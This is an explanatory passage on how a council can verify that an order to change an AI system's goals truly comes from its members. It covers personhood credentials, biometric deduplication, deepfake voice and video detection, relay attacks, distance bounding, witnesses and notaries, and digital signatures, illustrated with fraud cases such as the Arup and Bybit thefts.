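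Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online. Someone who enrols with four issuers then gets four credentials. That hardly matters to a forum trying to keep out a million bots, but in an election it would give some people four votes. An election therefore needs one issuer, or some way for issuers to compare their lists, which brings back part of the privacy risk.

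The design assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. The cryptographic assumption depends on certain mathematical problems remaining hard. The offline assumption is sound if the issuer meets every applicant, but Adler and colleagues also allow enrolment with a passport, reasoning that its holder must have passed in-person checks to get it. If the issuer accepts passports over a video link, an AI system only has to get hold of one and forge the video.

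An AI system, or whoever runs it, can also pay real people to enrol, and each of them receives a genuine credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services don't limit the use of each credential, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They recommend limits on use and regular renewal. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts would then have to find thousands of willing people and keep them willing, which is expensive but not impossible.

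### Counting everyone once

John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, explained in 2002 why it is hard to count participants who meet only through a network. He called the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. In his model, computers exchange messages and no central authority vouches for their identities. A computer can then test whether two others are distinct only by giving both a task that uses up a resource such as processing power.

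Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If participants' resources are tested at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants, because the same machine can take one test after another. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, because if *q* members are enough to admit someone, an attacker who controls *q* identities can admit as many more as he likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

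CAPTCHAs are a test of this kind, in which the resource is human attention. They worked until AI made that attention easy to imitate.

In Ford's pseudonym parties the resource is the human body, so ρ is 1 for rich and poor alike, and everybody takes the test at the same time. If there are parties in several towns, all the doors have to close at the same moment, whatever the local clocks show. If they closed at noon local time in both Badajoz in Spain and Elvas in Portugal, someone counted in Badajoz could drive the short distance to Elvas and be counted again, because Portugal is an hour behind.

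Everyone also has to turn up, so people who are ill, in prison or working that day don't get a token. The organisers must repeat the event whenever the tokens expire. This method would suit a town that votes once a year much better than a website that gains new users every minute.

### World ID and the arithmetic of matching

World ID uses biometrics to stop people from enrolling twice, so it doesn't need simultaneous events. It comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Adler and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI when they published their proposal, which favours no particular design and doesn't require biometrics. At World ID's top tier, a person looks into a device called the Orb, which photographs her irises and turns the images into codes. If the codes match nobody enrolled earlier, her phone receives a credential.

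World has also offered weaker tiers, based on a passport chip or just on a phone. A person with two nationalities can have two passports, and anybody can buy a second phone, so only the Orb tier comes close to limiting each person to one ID. A service that accepts World ID therefore needs to specify the tier.

The main objections concern privacy and consent. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned minors and given people too little information. In January 2025 Brazil's authority stopped it from paying people for scans, because payment could interfere with free consent. The company says that the Orb deletes the images and that separate organisations hold encrypted fragments of the codes, so none of them has a whole code. It argues that data stored this way is anonymous. Bavaria's regulator nonetheless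 ordered the company in December 2024 to provide a proper way for people to have their data deleted, and the company appealed. This dispute will be hard to settle with better engineering, because a system that has deleted all of someone's data can't detect when she enrols again.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in 2023 that a manufacturer could build a hidden flaw into the scanning devices and use it to create any number of imaginary people. World has published much of the Orb's software and hardware design, but outsiders still have to trust that each Orb was built to that design. Buterin also worried that people would sell or rent their credentials. World checks for this by comparing the phone user's face with a picture the Orb took at enrolment. This makes lending harder, but the owner can still show her face whenever a buyer asks.

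Any biometric system that counts people also runs into a problem of scale. Suppose 20 million people have enrolled, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. The system has to compare a new applicant with all 20 million. If she is honest and has never enrolled before, she can expect

20,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 2

false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance that she has none is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^20,000,000, or about e^−2, which is 14%. So she has about an 86% chance of matching at least one stranger and looking like a cheat. An error rate that would be superb for unlocking a phone is useless here.

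For searches like this, NIST allows at most one applicant in 1,000 to match somebody else falsely. To meet that limit with 20 million people enrolled, the software could make only about one false match in 20 billion comparisons. Requiring both irises to match could achieve this. If each eye has a false match rate of one in 10 million and the errors are independent, both eyes will match falsely once in 100 trillion comparisons. But a cheat who comes back for a second credential goes undetected if either eye fails to match. If that happens 1% of the time for each eye, about 2% of cheats will go undetected.

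NIST also requires a person to review the match before an organisation turns an applicant away, and gives the example of twins who submit photographs for separate accounts. A reviewer can compare the two photographs or call both people in. If the system has deleted the images and never recorded a name, the reviewer has very little to check the match against. These measures protect the people already enrolled, but they make it harder for a wrongly rejected applicant to show that the match was wrong.

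### A human, this human and an entitled human

Suppose an order to change the AI system's goals arrives with three genuine personhood credentials, all from one issuer. The clerk can conclude that three different people hold them but can't tell who those people are. The council's clause requires particular people, and these could be three council members or three strangers.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that personhood credentials don't detect impersonation. In one of their scenarios, a company lets customers create video avatars of themselves, and a customer creates one that looks like somebody else. His credential can't expose him, because it contains no legal identity to compare with the face. It does let the company ban him after someone complains, since he can't come back with a new account. So the credential helps limit how often a person can impersonate others, but a single impersonation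 is enough to forge an order.

If a meeting or document-signing service marks a participant as a verified human, that is good evidence that a real person enrolled at some point. Unless the service also checks a name, it is no evidence that the participant is, for example, the finance director. The person who enrolled may also have let an AI agent present the credential for them.

A passport or an identity wallet establishes who a person is, but not whether she may give the order. NIST expressly excludes decisions about entitlement from its guidelines. A former council member can still prove who she is, so the clerk also has to check the council register.

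### Replacing a lost credential

People lose phones, break signing devices and forget passcodes. The organisation must then repeat enrolment to tie a new credential to the same person, often for someone who is in a hurry and has just lost her best proof of identity. An attacker who can't steal a member's key can impersonate her, claim to have lost it and ask for a new one.

Suppose an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of copying a member's key, a one in 1,000 chance of deceiving the staff who enrol people on site, and a one in 20 chance of persuading the help desk to register a replacement. He will ring the help desk, so his chance is still one in 20 even if the council spends heavily on keys that nobody can copy.

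In a 2025 lawsuit, the bleach maker Clorox alleged that an attacker got into its network in 2023 by calling a help desk run by the contractor Cognizant and asking for new login details, which the staff provided without checking who was calling. If the complaint is accurate, the attacker didn't need a cloned voice. Cognizant denied responsibility and said that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk services.

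NIST encourages people to register at least two credentials at the start, so that losing one doesn't force them to enrol again. A council member could keep a second signing device in a safe. At the highest level, staff can also compare the person asking for a new key with the biometric sample stored at enrolment. This protects against a stranger who claims to be the account holder, but if the original enrolment was fraudulent, it helps the impostor recover the account.

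Recovery is harder for personhood credentials. If a woman loses her phone and her new one generates a new secret, all her pseudonyms change. She loses her accounts, and a forum that banned her can't recognise her when she returns. A troll could get around every ban by reporting a lost phone. The issuer can limit replacements to, say, one a year, but then someone whose phone is stolen twice in a year has to wait. It could instead keep a copy of everyone's secret, but that would let it work out their pseudonyms and trace them.

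If the council lets any two members vouch for a colleague who has lost her key, two members can issue an order that is supposed to need three signatures. They can falsely report that a third member has lost her key, register a key of their own in her name, and sign the order with all three keys.

A safer rule would make the member return to the records office and repeat the full enrolment. The clerk would cancel the old key at once, notify all five members through the addresses already on file, and wait a week before the new key could sign anything. That would be intolerable for someone locked out of her bank account, but the council can accept it because an order needs only three of the five members, so it can still act while two wait for new keys.

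## Checking a voice, a face or a person in the room

A council member who has lost her key has to tell the records office. The clerk must then decide whether the voice on the phone, or the face on a video call or at the desk, is hers.

### How well people recognise fakes

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested 604 listeners on clones of 220 people's voices, each made with a commercial service from two recordings of the speaker. In one experiment, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They weren't simply giving that answer to every pair, since the median listener said "same person" only 11% of the time when the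 clips came from two real people who sounded alike.

In the other experiment, listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

The speakers in these experiments were strangers, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. A clerk who has worked with a member for years may not do better. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which people who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

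A larger and newer experiment suggests that people are also coming to trust real voices less. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, about as many as in a 2021 version of the game, but they accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. The two versions used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop. The 71.2% figure also includes fakes from many older speech generators. Players identified only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial generators, which a fraudster can easily buy. Practice raised accuracy a little, from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds, with the right answer shown after every clip.

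People may misjudge voices partly because they listen for the wrong things. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who judged only 37.5% of them correctly. The study is too small for that figure to mean much, and it used generic AI voices instead of clones, but the participants' explanations are useful. They often took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had scripted the same "uh"s and pauses for both the human and the AI voices.

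The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining several media, such as video with sound, appear easier to detect than audio or text alone. Even so, when paid online workers judged videos for *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), most of their mistakes were fakes they had missed. Pooling several workers' answers caught more fakes but could also flag more real videos. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices, but skill with one didn't carry over to the other, so an office can't assume that its best listener will also be good at spotting fake faces.

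### Detection software in the laboratory and in use

Software does better than people on the same recordings. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, though only 83.7% of the time on speech from one newer family of generators. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells detectors.)

The best audio deepfake detectors now look almost perfect, but others perform so badly that knowing someone uses a detector means very little without knowing which one. The testing firm Podonos runs a public ranking based on 4,524 short clips, and keeps secret which ones are fake. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the October 2026 results for 28 detectors. The top two made three errors each. The weakest commercial product wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real speech on which it gave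 a verdict, and nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download did little or no better than guessing.

Readers also have reasons to discount the top scores. Selvarajan and colleagues work for the company that took first and second place. Most vendors ran their own software and sent in the answers, and under the current rules a vendor sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. The real speech comes from three public collections, which vendors can download and study. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that sound like phone calls but hasn't published results for them.

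Fakes that people share online have been much harder to detect than those in laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes shared in 2024 and measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Open-source detectors' AUC was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on the laboratory sets where researchers had first tested them. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

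Detectors have improved since then, but unevenly. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when its threshold is set so that it misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings. *DetectZoo* (2026) found a model with an equal error rate of 1.20% on In-the-Wild, a widely used set of natural recordings. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that another detector had a rate of 0.03% on the same set but 31.94% on a set of Mandarin speech. In a 2026 contest, the system described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) caught every fake the other participants had made, but it flagged 11.25% of the real recordings that the organisers had held back. A records office would learn more from trying a detector on a few hundred of its own phone calls than from these results.

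None of these tests involves an attacker who has studied the detector. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) cites research in which sophisticated attacks cut the share of fakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. It also warns that fakes missed by the most trusted detectors do the most damage, because people who trust a detector stop looking for other evidence.

### Why most alarms can be false

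Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of real calls. Out of a million calls, it catches 90 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 19,998 of the 999,900 real calls. Only 90 of its 20,088 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 220.

In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *d* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real calls that it flags, the chance that an alarm is correct is

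*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When fakes are rare, the false alarm rate, *f*, matters far more than the share of fakes caught, *d*. If a detector missed no fakes and had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, like the leaders in the Podonos ranking, about 1 alarm in 11 would be correct. At the contest's figure of 11.25%, about 1 alarm in 1,100 would be correct.

A detector's alarms are right much more often where fraud is common. Suppose the records office uses the first detector only on calls asking for a replacement key, and that 1 in 20 of those is fake. Out of 10,000 such calls, the detector correctly flags 450 fakes and wrongly flags 190 real callers, so an alarm is right about 70% of the time. That is a good reason for the clerk to stop and check. But the detector also misses 50 fakes, so about 1 in 190 of the calls that raise no alarm is still fraudulent. The office therefore can't treat the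 absence of an alarm as enough reason to issue a key.

### Liveness checks

A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera now. In some checks, the person must follow an unpredictable instruction, as NIST requires when staff enrol someone by video. Others flash colours on her screen and look for matching reflections on her skin, or measure the depth of her face. These methods work well against a photograph or an old recording, but less well against software that generates a face in real time and can make it follow instructions, especially in an injection attack.

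The attacker does at least have to work fast. Farid told Scientific American that he expects reliable detection of fakes on live calls before reliable detection of fake files. Someone forging a file can spend all day on it, while someone faking a video call has to produce every frame immediately. A detector that waits five seconds has hundreds of frames to examine. (Farid's company sells such a detector.)

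Another approach is to compare the face on the call with an earlier record. In April 2026 the video-call company Zoom began offering this through World, whose Orb device scans people's irises. According to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026), the check succeeds only if three images match: a signed picture from the person's visit to an Orb, a new face scan from the person's phone or computer, and a frame of the video other participants see. Both companies said that looking for flaws in video frames is becoming unreliable, though they were promoting an alternative.

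An attacker who puts a false face into the call now also has to get that face past the scan and make it match the signed picture. But the match doesn't give the clerk a name, so the clerk would still need to have recorded at enrolment which World ID belongs to which council member.

### A second impostor who confirmed the first

People who doubt a caller often look for a second opinion, and fraudsters have learned to provide one. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people over a scheme to steal about $129 million by impersonating company executives and lawyers. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the targets were often employees in accounts departments. An employee would get an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, in which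 AI copied the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The "executive" then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm.

The group also impersonated the lawyer, who told the employee where to send the money. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*, reports that one defendant kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues. The alleged victims included a bank, a financial technology company and two hospital systems. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested the three in Spain and Britain between June and September, and extradition requests were pending when the charges became public.

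An employee who rang the lawyer was checking with a second person whom the first impostor had chosen. A confirmation is good evidence only if it is much more likely when the request is genuine than when it is false. A real lawyer would almost certainly confirm a real deal, and an accomplice would certainly confirm a fake one, so the employee learned nothing from the "yes".

Now suppose she looks up the law firm's number herself and asks for the lawyer. Say he confirms a genuine deal 95 times in 100, and a fraudster can arrange a false confirmation on that line once in 100. If she previously thought the request was equally likely to be genuine or false, a "yes" should make her about 99% sure it is genuine.

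Seeing more people on a call doesn't help verify it if they all join through the caller's channel. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million after a video call. The Next Web reports that every other participant was a deepfake of a colleague. Phoning any of those colleagues at their desk would probably have exposed the fraud. That is presumably why the "lawyer" had a script for discouraging contact with colleagues, and why a request for secrecy should be a reason to check.

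Fraudsters also impersonate people in professions that others are used to obeying. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a voicemail to a Florida resident in the cloned voice of a local sheriff. It also mentions a private bank that transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the managing partner of a law firm.

### Call-backs, phrases and memories

The usual remedies require the person to do something an impostor should not be able to do, instead of trusting the impression that "this sounds like her". Each remedy relies on a different assumption.

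| Check | What it assumes | How an attacker can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hang up and call back on a number already on file | The number was correct when somebody recorded it, and it still reaches her | Persuade her phone company to move the number to his own SIM card |
| Ask for a phrase agreed in advance | Only the two of them know it, and both remember it | Find where she wrote it down, or trick her into saying it |
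| Ask about a shared memory | She remembers, and nobody else can find out | Search her messages, photographs and calendar |

Farid has used the first two. A lawyer working with him on a sensitive case got a call that showed Farid's number and used a copy of his voice. The lawyer became suspicious, called him back and learned that he hadn't rung. Callers can falsify the number that appears on the screen, so it had proved nothing, but dialling that number was a real test because the call went to Farid's own phone. They then agreed on a code word for the rest of the case.

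A code word is no longer secure once someone has said it to an impostor. A fraudster could ring a council member, claim to be the clerk, ask for the word and use it an hour later. The clerk and each member could instead agree on a list of paired words and use each pair only once. If one says "harbour", the other has to answer "candle", and then both cross out that pair. Each of them then has a written list to protect, which they could keep in a safe.

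In his 2024 essay *Ask security questions*, written after the Arup fraud, Vitalik Buterin proposed that people check each other's identity by asking about things they have done together, such as where they last had dinner or which film one of them disliked. People don't have to prepare anything, and they can think of a new question each time. He recommended combining these questions with other safeguards, such as code words and delays.

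The proposal works against a stranger with a cloned voice, but much less well against someone who has got into a member's accounts and can have an AI system read all of them. The restaurant is in her card statement, the film is in her messages, and the joke somebody made at a meeting is in the notes if an AI assistant took them. The safest questions are about things nobody recorded, but those are also the things honest people are most likely to forget.

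Better records can quickly weaken the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the clerk asks five questions and requires four right answers. A real member with an 85% chance of remembering each answer passes about 84% of the time. An impostor with a 40% chance of finding each answer in the member's records passes about 9% of the time. If better records raise that chance to 70%, he passes about 53% of the time. This calculation treats the questions as independent, which makes the test look stronger than it is, because an impostor who finds the member's diary may find all five answers at once. The clerk could require all five answers, but then more than half of genuine members would fail.

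### The chess player between two grandmasters

An impostor who doesn't know the answer can also get it from the person who does. In an old puzzle, someone who barely knows the rules of chess plays two grandmasters at once in separate rooms, taking black against the first and white against the second. She copies each move the first grandmaster makes into her game against the second, and copies the second's replies back into her game against the first. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so she will either win one game or draw both. Neither opponent can find anything wrong with her moves, because a grandmaster chose them.

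A relay attack on the records office would work in the same way. An impostor rings the clerk, posing as the member, while an accomplice rings the member, posing as the clerk. When the clerk asks for the word that goes with "harbour", the accomplice asks the member for it, and the impostor gives the clerk her answer a few seconds later. They can relay a question about last month's dinner in the same way. If the clerk wants to see the member turn her head on video, the accomplice asks her to turn it and passes the picture on. Harder questions wouldn't stop the attack, because the real member answers them. A perfect deepfake detector wouldn't stop it either, because the face is real.

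Hanging up and dialling the member's number helps, because it takes the attacker out of the middle. It also helps if the clerk and the member always include the purpose in the exchange ("harbour, for a new signing key"), because the accomplice then has to repeat it or change it. A member who hasn't lost her key will be surprised to hear that she's replacing it, and if the accomplice changes the purpose, her reply won't match what the clerk expects.

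Relays work between machines too. Thieves steal keyless-entry cars by holding one radio near the owner's front door and another beside the car. The radios pass messages between the car and the key in the hallway, and the car unlocks because the response comes from the right key.

### Measuring distance with light

In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way to detect such relays. Their method, distance bounding, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, so a device that answers quickly enough must be nearby. For a council member's signing device, it would work like this.

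1. Her device picks a secret string of random bits (ones and zeros) and sends the clerk's device a sealed version, which it can't change afterwards.
2. The clerk's device sends one random bit and starts a clock. Hers compares it with the next secret bit, immediately sends back 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, and the clerk's device stops the clock.
3. They repeat this, say, 20 times.
4. Her device opens the sealed string and signs a record of every bit it received and sent. The clerk's device compares this with its own record.

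Her device can't answer early, because each answer depends on a bit that hasn't arrived. A relay can wait for each bit and pass it on, but if her device is far away the answers come back late. The relay could instead send her device guessed bits in advance. Each guess is right half the time, and the signed record exposes a wrong one, so the chance of getting through 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

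If *t* is the time from sending a bit to receiving the answer, and *t*₀ is the time that the answering device needs for its calculation, the distance is at most

*c*(*t* − *t*₀)/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. In one microsecond light covers 300 metres, so a microsecond of slack in the timing allows the device to be 150 metres away. That could put it in another building. If the clerk wants to know that it is within a metre and a half of his desk, the uncertainty must be under ten nanoseconds. This is why the method uses single bits and a very simple calculation. Producing a whole digital signature takes much longer, and if the clerk's device allowed a millisecond for it, an attacker with a faster chip could use the time saved to relay messages over as much as 150 kilometres.

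The same formula shows why this doesn't work on a human being. People take around a fifth of a second to react to a signal. Light could travel 30,000 kilometres and back in that time, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. The clerk therefore can't rule out any country, however fast a member answers on a video call.

So distance bounding locates a device, not the person carrying it. A fast answer from the member's key shows that the key is near the desk, but an assistant may have borrowed it. Distance bounding is a good defence for a car or a locked door, where the main danger is that someone relays the signal from a key the owner still has at home. The council also needs somebody to see who is holding the key.

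### What a witness in the room can establish

Under the council's third draft, each member signs in front of the clerk. The clerk can see that a living person is there, that she works the device herself and that nobody is standing over her. An impostor would have to appear in person, so relaying the member's face or voice wouldn't help him. He could also visit only one desk at a time and might be arrested there, whereas the defendants in the $129 million case allegedly targeted thousands of companies from abroad.

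Presence helps less in establishing who she is, unless the witness already knows her. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, although checking faces was part of their job. The clerk of a five-member council can get to know every member. A new clerk should bring someone who knows the members, or repeat the biometric comparison from enrolment.

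Notaries are professional witnesses who have no stake in the document. In the United States, a notary typically checks the signer's identity, watches her sign or hears her confirm that the signature is hers, and can refuse if she seems confused or unwilling. The notary usually doesn't confirm that the document is true, or that the signer understands it or has the authority to sign it for a company. German notaries are lawyers, and for many important contracts they must also read the text aloud to the parties.

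Many American states now let people appear before a notary by video. The Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model for state laws, requires a recording of the session and, if the notary doesn't know the person, additional identity checks. The recording helps if a member later denies having signed, because a judge can watch it and experts can examine it with better detectors than anyone had on the day.

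But over video, the notary sees only what the camera shows. Someone behind the laptop may be holding up instructions or threatening the signer's child. The notary can't tilt the signer's passport or feel its paper. The video also comes from the signer's own computer, so it could be fake. England let people witness wills by video during the pandemic, but that permission expired in January 2024, and witnesses must again be physically present. For council members in another city, a second clerk there would be better than a video link, because he can see the whole room.

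### One body, one mind, acting unaided

Even a witness in the room assumes that the words come from the speaker's own mind, without outside help.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested this assumption in the late 1970s. He had people wear a hidden earpiece and repeat whatever he said to them from another room. Teachers interviewed a boy of 11 or 12 who was speaking Milgram's words, and didn't notice that the boy wasn't answering for himself. In *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie used a chatbot instead, and a person in the room spoke its lines to participants who didn't know about the arrangement. The vast majority didn't sense that they were dealing with a machine. Chatbots were so poor at the time that most people who talked to the same program through a text screen did sense it.

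Today's AI models would give much better answers, and a member could hear them through an earpiece or read them on smart glasses. This help doesn't invalidate her signature if she has decided to approve the order, but it does defeat some of the clerk's tests. If he asks her to explain the order in her own words to check that she has read it, she can fluently explain a text she has never seen. Questions about shared memories also become unreliable again, because an impostor who looks enough like her to pass could have an AI system search her records during the conversation.

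The council could require members to leave phones, glasses and earpieces outside the room. Most people could do this easily, but many hearing aids can now play sound from a phone, and a member who depends on one can't take part without it. The clerk would have to lend her a plain amplifier for the hour, or accept that he may not know whose answers he is hearing.

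## Checking a cryptographic signature

The clerk can watch a member press a button on her signing device, but he can't check the number it produces by eye. He runs a program that reports whether the number matches the order and the key listed for her in the register. How far he can rely on that report depends on what the program calculates.

### Making and checking a signature

A signature scheme has three procedures: generating a pair of keys, signing with the secret key, and verifying with the public key. The example below uses RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, with numbers small enough to check on a calculator.

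1. To generate keys, the member's device picks two secret prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. It then finds two powers, 3 and 27, that undo each other when it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 55. (They do so because 3 × 27 is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1).) The device publishes 55 and 3, and keeps 27 secret.
2. To sign the message "2", the device computes 2^27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 18.
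3. To verify the signature, the clerk's program computes 18^3 = 5,832, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 2. That matches the message, so the program accepts.

Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the secret number, 27. In a modern key, the product has at least 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that people have studied factoring for about 350 years.

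An order is much longer than one number, so the device first applies a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. The device then signs the hash.

### What a forger must not be able to do

Cryptographers still use the definition of a secure signature that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Rivest gave in 1988, in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. It takes the form of a game. The attacker gets the public key. He may then submit any messages he likes and receive a genuine signature on each, choosing every message after seeing the earlier signatures. He wins if he can produce a valid signature *s* on some message *m* that he never submitted. If *Q* is the set of messages he did submit, the scheme is secure when,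 for every attacker with realistic computing power,

Pr[*s* is valid for *m*, and *m* is not in *Q*]

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length.

The attacker gets to choose messages for the signer to sign because real signers sign what other people put in front of them, as when a council member signs receipts and minutes that visitors have drafted. A forged signature on gibberish also counts as a win for the attacker, because the designer of a scheme can't know which strings of bytes some machine will treat as a command.

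An attacker can win the game against the small version of RSA above. Suppose he asks for signatures on 2 and 3, and gets 18 and 42. He multiplies them to get 756, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 41. Since 41^3 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 55, he now has a valid signature on 6, which the member never signed, without knowing her secret key. Hashing the message and adding fixed formatting, known as padding, prevents this, because the product of two signatures is then no longer a valid signature on any properly formatted message.

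Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) reports that in 2026 researchers forged unpadded RSA signatures for a 1024-bit key, using 1,380 core-years of computing over about five months. The method dates from 2007 and is somewhat faster than factoring the key. The attack mainly endangers old equipment, because it doesn't work on the padded signatures most people use and 1024-bit keys were already obsolete. But the attackers never recovered the secret key, so an office that investigated such a forgery by checking whether the key had leaked would wrongly conclude that the signature was genuine.

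An attacker may not need to forge a signature if a member uses one key for several purposes. Many systems let people log in by signing a random number that the server sends. An attacker who runs a fake login page could instead send the hash of an order to change the AI system's goals. If the member's device signs the hash unchanged, the attacker has her valid signature on the order. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's definition doesn't cover this attack, because the member signed exactly the message the attacker chose.

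A separate key for council orders would stop this. A copied signature stays valid, so each order should also contain the name of the system, a serial number and an expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker could present last year's genuine order again after the council had reversed it.

### From a valid signature to an approved order

If the scheme is secure, a valid signature proves that someone able to use this key signed these bytes. To conclude that this member approved this order, the clerk must also assume that the key was enrolled to the right member, that only she controlled it, that the screen showed her the text the device signed, and that she understood it.

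Even if the signing equipment hasn't been tampered with, members may not understand what they are signing. An AI system's standing goals may be a long technical file, and a member could read every line without seeing what the system would do differently. The council can require a one-page description in plain words and have members sign it together with the file. If the two later conflict, the signed page is good evidence of what the members thought they were approving. Whoever writes the page has a good deal of influence, so a second engineer should check it against the file.

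### Keeping a key under one person's control

Malware can copy a key stored in a file on a laptop, and the owner won't notice because she still has hers. A smart card, a USB signing device or the security chip in a phone computes the signature internally and is built never to release the key. A thief then usually needs both the device and its passcode. Some manufacturers also supply an attestation, a signed statement that a particular key was generated inside a particular kind of device. The clerk should ask for one at enrolment, because otherwise a member could register a key that also exists elsewhere.

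Malware can misuse the key without stealing it. It can wait until the member has entered her passcode and then send the device a second order to sign. A device that requires a button press for each signature limits the damage to one signature per press, and she may wonder why she has to press twice. If the malware replaces her order instead of adding another, she presses only once, as expected, and the button gives her no warning.

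Some providers keep the keys on their own servers, and people approve each signature from a phone. Losing the phone then does less harm, but sole control depends on the provider's staff and software. The European standard for such services, EN 419241-1, has two levels. The higher one requires each approval to be specific to the document and the key, so that the server can't use it to sign something else. A council that used such a service should insist on the higher level.

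A fingerprint reader makes it harder for a member to lend her device, but many phones let the owner register a second person's finger, so the council still needs the clerk to watch her sign.

### Whether the screen shows what the device signs

Engineers call the remaining requirement "what you see is what you sign". Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen used the phrase, with a question mark, as the title of a 1998 article. The requirement is hard to meet because a person sees a program's display of the bytes that the device signs, not the bytes themselves.

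A signed PDF can show its reader something the signer never saw. In *Shadow Attacks* (2021), Christian Mainka, Vladislav Mladenov and Simon Rohlmann prepared documents with hidden content, had someone sign the visible version, and then made a small change that revealed the hidden content. Of the 29 PDF viewers they tested, 16 failed to detect at least one version of the attack because they treated the change as harmless. The council would do better to sign plain text, which has no layers that can hide content.

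In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by changing what its staff saw. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that paid out only when several authorised people had signed, and those signers used a website run by a company called Safe to prepare and approve transfers. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer, used it to gain access to the website's code, and added a few lines that took effect only for particular wallets, including Bybit's.

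When Bybit's staff opened what looked like a routine transfer between two company wallets, the page showed the expected amount and destination. But it sent their signing devices a different instruction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves controlled. The staff signed, the wallet accepted their signatures, and the thieves emptied it. About two minutes later, the thieves restored the website's original code.

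The people, the keys and the signatures were all genuine. The signers' hardware devices had their own screens, but they couldn't display this kind of instruction in readable form. Adding more signers wouldn't have helped if they had all used the same website. A signer could have caught the change by computing the hash of the intended transfer on a separate computer, with software from another source, and comparing it with the hash the device was about to sign.

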